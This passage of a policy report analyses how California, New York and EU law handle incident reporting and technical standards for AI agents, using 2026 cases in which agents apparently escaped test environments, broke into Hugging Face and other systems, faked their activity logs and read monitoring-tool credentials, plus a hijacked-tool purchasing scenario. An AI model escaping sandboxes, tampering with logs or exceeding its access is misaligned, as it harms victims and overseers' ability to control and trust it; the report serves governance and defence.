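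Removing a model's trained refusals takes much less computation than that, yet it can make the model considerably more dangerous. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the firm as a provider, but a firm that followed the test would conclude that it had no duties as a provider. SB 53 does not cover the firm either, because it defines a frontier developer by the computation the company itself used or intends to use. The firm may be best placed to prevent an intrusion, because it chooses the agent's tools, passwords and supervision, but it has the fewest duties.

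The hiring agent, by contrast, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the AI Act regulates it in detail. Its vendor will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, assess whether the system complies and register it in an EU database. The employer will have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Until those duties begin, applicants in the EU must rely mainly on other laws, including the data-protection rules on automated decisions. An employer that uses a general office assistant to screen applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not build the assistant.

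### Open-weight developers abroad

The AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. Neither exemption applies if the model poses systemic risk. So on paper, a Chinese developer of a highly capable open-weight model has the same duties as OpenAI.

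The definition of systemic risk may exclude some of these developers. It covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a provider above the compute threshold can contest its classification by showing that its model is less capable. A developer that is always six months behind could try this argument with every release, even though each model would have the capabilities that worried regulators six months earlier. The Commission could answer that a free and popular model has a comparable impact, which is another ground for designation. But a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve is better suited to regulating new dangers than the spread of existing ones.

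California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but this would breach SB 53 only if training the model took more than 10^26 operations and the company and its affiliates exceeded the revenue limit. The state might also struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China. China's own rules do little to address this problem. They focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web.

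The US federal government left open models out of its review, at least at first. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the resulting framework gave the government 30 days to review closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The framework excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them after release.

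Officials soon told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add them. The government had still not published the framework in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

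Leaving out open-weight models hinders efforts to control the spread of new dangers more than efforts to spot them. Closed models usually reach a new hacking ability first, so reviewing them should give the government some months of warning. But a developer can fix or withhold an open-weight model before release and cannot recall it afterwards, so a pre-release review is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

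Adding them would help mainly with American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, and Chinese companies have little reason to give the US government unreleased models. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order does not even explain how the government would obtain a model from an American company that declined.

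### The case for relying on existing law

Older laws avoid most of these problems because they don't need to define a frontier model. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tool the intruder uses. A company may have to pay damages for negligence or for injuries caused by a defective product. Banks and hospitals must follow the rules of their sectors whether an agent, ordinary software or a person does the work. These laws cover the small firm that SB 53 leaves out, and they don't go out of date when somebody finds a cheaper way to train a model.

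Some of them also work before any harm occurs. EU data-protection law requires companies to design safeguards into their systems, and sector regulators can demand risk assessments and controls. Even a law that only provides for damages gives a company a reason to limit what its agents can do. Gardhouse and colleagues, who do not defend the AI Act's approach, want governance to draw more on contract, tort and financial law. Legislators can also combine AI-specific rules with other laws, as SB 53 does by explicitly leaving duties and remedies under those laws in place.

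This approach is hard to apply to the agent incidents of 2026. Computer-crime laws generally punish people who intentionally access systems without permission. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a court cannot convict a model. Criminal law is better suited to the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for hacking, but American and European prosecutors have little chance of arresting hackers whom a foreign government protects.

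Negligence law is more promising for accidents. Reed and colleagues explain that legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible person took against them. OpenAI would find it difficult to argue in its defence that nobody can foresee what an autonomous system will do, because its staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May and it resumed the tests in July after an outage that the agents had caused. The public disclosures since then will make similar accidents easier to foresee and so harder for the next developer to excuse.

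Still, it is uncertain how courts will rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that product liability, negligence and contract law so far apply to agents only by analogy, with inconsistent results. Product liability fits the coding agent reasonably well, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software. It fits OpenAI's research model poorly because the company never supplied that model as a product.

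Reed and colleagues also doubt that the company using an agent should bear all the responsibility. That company may not know about a weakness the model's developer discovered, or the harm may come from several choices that were each reasonable. Courts can divide the blame between companies under existing law, but they usually do so years later, using evidence that would have been more useful to the company before it switched the agent on.

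After an intrusion, a court can award compensation, punish an offender and make a company hand over its records. But liability law does not normally require a developer to test a model before release, and no court can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Damages are also of little use if the defendant is anonymous or has no money. A civil claimant must usually show a loss, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the agents on the German wiki. The victim must also know about the intrusion, and those that Anthropic reached had not noticed theirs.

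## Mandatory incident reporting

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems, and some other victims in 2026 did not know they had been breached. Legislators use mandatory incident reporting to narrow such gaps in knowledge. It requires a company that knows about a serious event to tell a public authority, usually by a fixed deadline. The authority can then warn others, investigate the cause or ask for a change in the law. Reports come after the event, so at best they limit the damage and make a repeat less likely.

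### From the event to the authority

A reporting law has to define which events companies must report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They distinguish between a hazard (a dangerous condition in a system), a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) and a harm event. In the Hugging Face case, the software flaw that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment was a hazard. The agents' first unauthorised access to the internet in May was close to a near miss, and the July intrusion was a harm event. A law that covers only harm events would not have required a report until July.

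The reporting deadline depends on when the company learns of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York's stricter rule gives a developer 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to support a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A developer in New York therefore can't delay the deadline by leaving its internal investigation unfinished.

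A short deadline gets a warning out sooner but leaves less time to find out what happened. California and New York therefore accept a brief first report, which gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later. The EU's Code of Practice requires much more, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that has signed the Code must also describe the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of its model's involvement and its own response. It must later add an analysis of the root causes and any near misses that seem connected.

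Whoever receives incident reports needs enough expertise to tell urgent ones from routine ones. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. The office must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review those from the public. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

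SB 53's reporting section does not say what the developer must do after the review. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The provider must also tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later study of the causes. A similar rule for frontier developers would have been useful in early July, when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board while rebuilding an affected system.

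California and New York are both cautious about the last step, telling others who may be at risk. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, though officials may pass them to other parts of government. Each state's office must send the governor and legislators a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Neither law's reporting section requires the developer to tell the victim.

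| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Standard deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, its customer becomes aware |
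| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Code: 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authority in the country where the incident occurred |
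| Later reports | Optional amendments | Optional amendments | Code: updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Complete report if the first was incomplete |

The Code's deadlines apply only to companies that have signed it. Others must interpret "without undue delay" for themselves. New York has the shortest standard deadline, and a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But even a short deadline covers only events that meet the definition of a reportable incident.

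### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The threshold is the act's definition of a critical safety incident. In AGORA's copy of the act, an event qualifies if it is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
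- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and does not happen in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only if somebody is hurt, and as far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. This is more surprising for loss of control, because OpenAI had plainly lost control of hundreds of agents. The clause on catastrophic risk doesn't apply either, because the attack caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

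The deception clause comes closest to applying. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a monitoring tool that had raised an alert about the agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

The exclusion for evaluations in California's act appears only in the deception clause, and it covers only evaluations meant to draw out deception against the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion does not apply to it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

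The requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a more serious obstacle. The state could argue that the loss of some private data and credentials is weak evidence of the risk of a disaster with 50 deaths. A critic could answer that the act lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the agents did both. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the wording did not require it.

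A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for ordinary security problems, such as an employee losing a laptop, but it is a weak answer here because the company's own models carried out the intrusion. In a press release on the California State Senate website, even the bill's author, Scott Wiener, described the duty as covering "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control", without the injury condition.

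Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at the hearing that no frontier company had met the act's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". With a threshold this high, the state can learn almost nothing from a lack of reports, because it can't tell a company that hides incidents from one that has none to report.

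OpenAI has since called for a stronger SB 53. The simplest change would be to delete the injury condition from the clause on loss of control. Legislators would also have to define loss of control, which the act does not do. Otherwise a developer might have to report every agent that ignored an instruction.

### The same events under EU law

The EU's threshold for harm is lower. The AI Act defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A single death qualifies, and property damage has no billion-dollar minimum. But DLA Piper considers many of the terms vague. The definition also doesn't mention cyberattacks, although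 the Code does and gives signatories such as OpenAI five days to report a serious one.

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the intrusion reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

A company can meet the reporting deadline and still report an incident after it becomes public. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and accepted responsibility publicly the next day. If the Code's five days ran from 20 July, the company could have reported on time as late as 25 July, four days after officials in Brussels could have read about the case on its blog. The objection that regulators should not learn of an intrusion from a company blog therefore applies to the Code's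 deadline as well as to the company.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident to the Commission. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI sent an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets link their accounts to the same Commission warning, that incident reporting is not just a "tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the report concerned. If TNW is right, the missing date matters a great deal, because Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a report "without undue delay", the agents were active from May, and some OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the company confirmed the case in September.

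The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attacks. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which is easy to defend when nobody can show any damage. The EU's definition, like California's, works badly for agents that escape control without causing measurable harm.

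Unreleased models pose a further problem for the EU, because Article 55 applies only once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to an "internal-only research model", but the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The AI Office therefore had a firmer basis for expecting a report than if the research model had acted alone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

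California's SB 53 already requires incident reporting for unreleased models. Extending reporting to internal models would therefore help most in the EU, while California needs a lower threshold for harm.

### What aviation and data-breach reporting show

Aviation is the most common model for proposals on AI incident reporting. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. NASA is a research agency and has no power to take away a pilot's licence. The system keeps reports confidential, and other American aviation reporting offers limited immunity from enforcement, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

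Incident reporting systems can capture a large share of incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7%. The 91% figure shows that the records are fairly complete, not that reporting made flying safer. A safety effect is much harder to show, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

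Data-breach laws work differently, because they warn the victims. According to KQED, California requires hacked companies to disclose a breach, and customers can then change a password or watch a bank account. Cybersecurity reporting can also protect other potential targets. The UK government's *Incident reporting* describes a bill that would require a brief first notice and then a second report, so that the authorities can support the victim and help other organisations strengthen their defences. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, since nobody can count the attacks that failed because of a warning.

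AI lacks several of the conditions that support incident reporting in aviation, including an independent investigator. Airlines, their regulator and accident investigators are separate organisations, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. None of the four duties in the table provides for an independent investigator. METR and Redwood Research studied the July agents at OpenAI's request, but according to Mission Local their investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to study how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

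The methods for learning from AI incidents are immature too. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and warns that collecting information does not by itself reduce risk.

AI agents require more detailed incident records than most other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing AI incident databases are insufficient for agents, and that analysts should also examine the training and design choices that make incidents more likely. For security incidents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds to that list what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated and how the agents communicated. A report on the Hugging Face intrusion that left out the message board would have missed much of the explanation.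 California would still accept that report, because its form requires only a "short and plain statement".

Lessons from incidents also last longer in aviation than in AI. An airline may fly one type of aircraft for decades, so one repair protects passengers on thousands of later flights. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and the next model may escape its test environment in a different way. Findings about contractors, network settings and stored passwords should stay useful for longer than findings about one model's behaviour.

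### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

The warning signs at OpenAI are the best argument for reporting near misses. On 27 June, a month after the May escape, a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move around the network, but on-call staff let the test continue. Constantin reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

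A duty to report the May escape would have given an outside authority about a month's notice, even with a 15-day deadline. It might also have alerted OpenAI's leaders sooner, since a company seldom sends a regulator a report its leaders have not seen.

Near misses, such as escapes that do little damage, may reveal the same weaknesses as serious incidents. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed one such escape the day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion: a different unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses national reporting systems partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses. The EU's Code partly meets that criterion, because it asks for near-miss data only when a company is already reporting a connected serious incident.

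The main objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wants EU reporting to focus on "genuinely serious harms", such as those that materially affect people's health or disrupt critical infrastructure.

The concern that officials would receive too many reports is realistic. The lowest cheating rate that AISI found in its hacking tests was 8%. At that rate, the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would have contained more than 11,000 attempts to cheat. If Anthropic had to report each one, officials would struggle to read them all and could easily miss the few that mattered.

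A narrower trigger would avoid most of these reports. Legislators could require a report when an agent gets out of a closed test environment or enters somebody else's systems without permission, even if nobody can show harm. Anthropic found only six runs in which its models had entered other organisations' real systems. The rule would have covered those runs, the Hugging Face intrusion and the escape in May, but not ordinary cheating inside a test. A regulator could also accept one report for many similar events, as the Code does. Otherwise the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack could have led to 700 reports.

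BSA's narrower focus would keep the number of reports even lower, but it would probably have excluded every known intrusion of 2026. For accidents with agents, that seems too much to miss for the sake of fewer reports.

### Deadlines, immunity and secrecy

A shorter deadline helps most when the trigger is early. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the alert of 27 June. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems, but a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before they got in. Under California's actual definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report on either date.

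Very short deadlines are a problem because the people who understand an intrusion best are usually busy trying to stop it. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report is a sensible compromise. The recipient must also be able to act on the notice. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports, but its reporting section gives the office no power to halt a test.

Legal protection could encourage people to come forward. SB 53 protects employees who reveal evidence of critical risks or violations, according to Wiener's press release, and keeps their reports out of the public record. Companies have less assurance. The European Commission says a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting a serious incident, but act legal says it "remains to be seen" whether this will hold in practice.

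Full immunity would go too far, because a company could escape the consequences of a reckless test by reporting it. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, since the threat of fines discourages the voluntary reports that learning depends on. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. For AI agents, a body without the power to fine could collect confidential reports of near misses. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of intrusions and penalise companies that concealed them.

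Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report incidents but can keep others from learning from them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a yearly report that protects their identities may have to leave out most of the useful detail. The report would also be slow, since an incident that California's office reviewed in February 2027 might not appear until January 2028. At the growth rate METR currently measures, the tasks that agents can handle would be about eight times as long by then.

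Developers could warn one another sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were using the agreement. A public authority that received incident reports could instead send every developer a short warning within days, without naming the company involved.

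Victims need a more direct warning, because an organisation cannot fix a security weakness if it does not know that anyone has exploited it. Legislators could follow the basic rule of data-breach law and require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its agents entered. This would add little work, since the developer has to identify the victim anyway to write a useful report.

### Events that nobody notices

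Companies cannot report incidents they have not discovered. Anthropic discovered its April intrusion only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face case. A report three months after the event could still have met a deadline that runs from discovery.

TNW makes a similar point about the German wiki, where outside researchers found the agents. It says no monitoring had caught them, but that is probably too strong, because the activity stopped after visits linked to OpenAI. If someone at the company had noticed, the failure was in disclosure as well as detection, and a reporting duty can do more about disclosure than about detection.

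Developers will get better at detecting incidents only if they are required to look for them. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" relevant information about serious incidents. The Code also requires them to record such information before anything goes wrong and keep it for at least five years. American legislators could go further by requiring developers to search their test records regularly for signs of agents outside the test environment, as Anthropic did in July.

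Outsiders can find some of what developers miss. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people because information about an incident is often scattered among them. In California and New York, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. The researchers who found the wiki edits might therefore have been able to report them in California, although the office receiving the report would not have had to read it. Testing contractors may know more than the public does. Irregular provided the test environments for both Anthropic and Meta, but SB 53 requires frontier developers, not their contractors, to report incidents.

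Incidents involving open-weight models are the hardest to report. Z.ai cannot see what a criminal does with a copy of GLM-5.3 on rented chips, and the criminal will not file a report, so the victim is the most likely source of information. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency administers a separate reporting system for critical infrastructure under a 2022 law. A power company can describe an attack without knowing which model the attacker used, and its report may be the first evidence that somebody is using a newly released model in real attacks.

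## Technical standards for AI agents

Investigators need reliable records to explain an incident, but METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A technical standard could require companies to keep logs where an agent cannot change them. Laws usually leave out this kind of detail. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and relies on standards to specify how. Standards also look faster than legislation, because the issuing body can revise them without a vote in parliament.

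### How a standard is made and gains force

A standard is a published set of requirements or recommendations for a product, a process or an organisation. Committees of experts write most formal standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). Their members are national standards organisations from 34 countries. The two bodies' joint AI committee drafts a text, publishes it for comment and revises it, and then the national organisations vote on it. Companies can choose whether to follow the resulting standard.

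The standard gains legal force in a separate step. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that its staff first check whether the text accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that any high-risk system meeting the standard also meets the law (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can comply in some other way, but it must then show that its system meets the law.

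The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, as the European Commission noted in its request to the standards bodies. The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A provider that follows EN 18286 must still show by other means that its system keeps adequate logs and that people can oversee it.

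Standards can also influence companies without an official citation. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A hospital can refuse to buy an agent that doesn't meet a standard, or write the standard into the contract so that it can sue a supplier that ignores it. An insurer could make compliance a condition of cover. In a negligence case, a court could compare what a company did with the recommendations of a well-known standard.

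Buyers can use government guidance in the same way. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises companies that buy agents to check the contract terms on security, performance and data protection. It also suggests asking the vendor for separate credentials for each agent and a record of the tools each agent uses. If the vendor can't provide them, the buyer should consider another product or give the agent less access.

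### Management standards and technical standards

The best-known AI standards cover how an organisation manages its work. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance, whereas a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001.

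A technical standard in the narrower sense specifies what the system itself must do. For example, a management standard might require a company to decide who can approve payments, whereas a technical standard might require the payment system to reject any transfer above €5,000 that nobody has approved. An auditor would check the first mostly by reading documents and interviewing staff, while a tester could check the second by trying to send €5,001 without approval.

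EN 18286 is a management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It applies to every sector and was not written specifically for agents. A company needs good management to set sensible limits for its agents and keep them up to date, but it can have excellent procedures and still give an agent far too much access.

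AI management standards may not be interchangeable. In May 2024 the EU's AI Office signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives it no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### What a standard for agents would have to specify

Two government documents from 2026, Singapore's framework and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), come close to a list of requirements for agents. The directorate wrote its document with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The two documents agree on most of the main points, but neither is precise enough to serve as a technical standard.

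**Identity.** Each agent needs its own identity, which it proves with a cryptographic key, so that other systems can identify which agent is acting. The Five Eyes agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to all others. IMDA would also tie each agent to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and record who it is acting for. It acknowledges that current identity systems, which are mostly designed for a single individual, do not work well for an agent that serves several people or creates other agents.

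**Limited permissions.** An agent should have only the access its task requires. A system that checks permissions only when the agent starts up may keep honouring an outdated approval, so the Five Eyes agencies want every request checked. IMDA advises against letting users give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also prefers limits enforced outside the model. A prompt that tells an agent not to open the payroll database may fail if an attacker overrides it, but a database that rejects the agent's key blocks access even if the agent tries to open it.

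**Action logs.** A useful log shows which tools the agent used, what information it retrieved and how its permissions changed. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents have no write access to their logs, and that a person review any request to delete one. The volume of records is harder to manage, because agents can produce logs so long and repetitive that a reviewer misses the important entries.

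**Human approval.** IMDA says irreversible steps should need approval, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. The Five Eyes agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which steps need approval. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, to catch those who approve everything. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the request.

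Listing every irreversible step in advance can be hard. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. Few people listing dangerous actions would have included changes to a gym waiting list. A broader rule, such as requiring approval for any change to another person's records, would have covered the case.

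IMDA wants companies to be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that operators may need to interrupt or halt agents. A technical standard for stopping agents would have to be more exact, specifying how quickly the agent must stop, whether any agents it has created must stop too, and who cancels its credentials. It should also cover unfinished work, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

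A new model or tool can change how an agent behaves, so earlier test results may no longer apply. IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which changes trigger a review and to examine riskier changes more closely. It also recommends running the same test several times, because an agent may respond differently to identical requests.

### A purchasing agent

The Five Eyes guidance describes how a purchasing agent could go wrong. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because, in the logs, a trusted agent appears to be doing its job.

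Suppose a hospital uses a similar agent to order supplies and lets it pay known suppliers up to €5,000 without approval. The table shows which requirement should catch each failure.

| Failure | Requirement that should catch it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked delivery-tracking tool tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details | Limited permissions: the agent can place orders but cannot edit supplier records | The tool can still influence what the agent orders |
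| The agent tries to pay a €40,000 invoice | Human approval | A tired reviewer approves it without checking |
| An intruder with a stolen password poses as the agent | Identity: the payment system demands proof from the agent's own key | An intruder who controls the real agent passes the check |
| Nobody knows why the agent placed a fraudulent order | Action log | The hospital has already lost the money |
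| The agent keeps repeating the same order | A means of stopping it | Nobody notices until the first lorries arrive |
| After an update, the agent skips price comparisons whenever a supplier writes "urgent" | Tests after updates | The tests contain no such message |

An attacker could still get around the €5,000 limit. If a known supplier were part of the fraud, the hijacked agent could pay it €4,900 ten times without needing approval. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that actions can cause harm in combination even when each one is authorised. The hospital therefore also needs a limit on total spending. With a limit of €10,000 a day, a person would have to approve the third payment in a day.

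Similar controls already exist. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. IMDA gives no results from attempts to break this control.

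The Five Eyes agencies might well advise the hospital not to use this agent at all. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying invoices probably doesn't qualify.

### The state of the work in late 2026

The European standards carry the most legal weight, but they are late. Euronews reported that they were due by August 2025 and had been delayed to 2026. In October 2025, the standards bodies asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The delay was one of the official reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

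EN 18286 came out in July 2026, but the standards most relevant to agents were still drafts that month, including CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity. The finished versions will support only the rules on high-risk systems. Those rules probably would not cover the hospital's agent, because ordering supplies is not one of the uses the Act lists.

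The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which CAISI leads, supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on security and identity. It first asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should prove their identity, with deadlines in March and April. Its planned guidelines are voluntary.

Singapore has moved faster. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Companies do not have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

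| Document | Date | What it asks for | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026; cited October 2026 | A quality management system for providers of high-risk AI | No, but following it gives a presumption of conformity |
| European logging and cybersecurity standards | Drafts in July 2026 | Technical requirements for high-risk AI | No; they would give a presumption once cited |
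| NIST's agent standards initiative | Began 17 February 2026 | Comments and participation from industry | No |
| NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring deployed AI systems | 2026 | Nothing compulsory | No |
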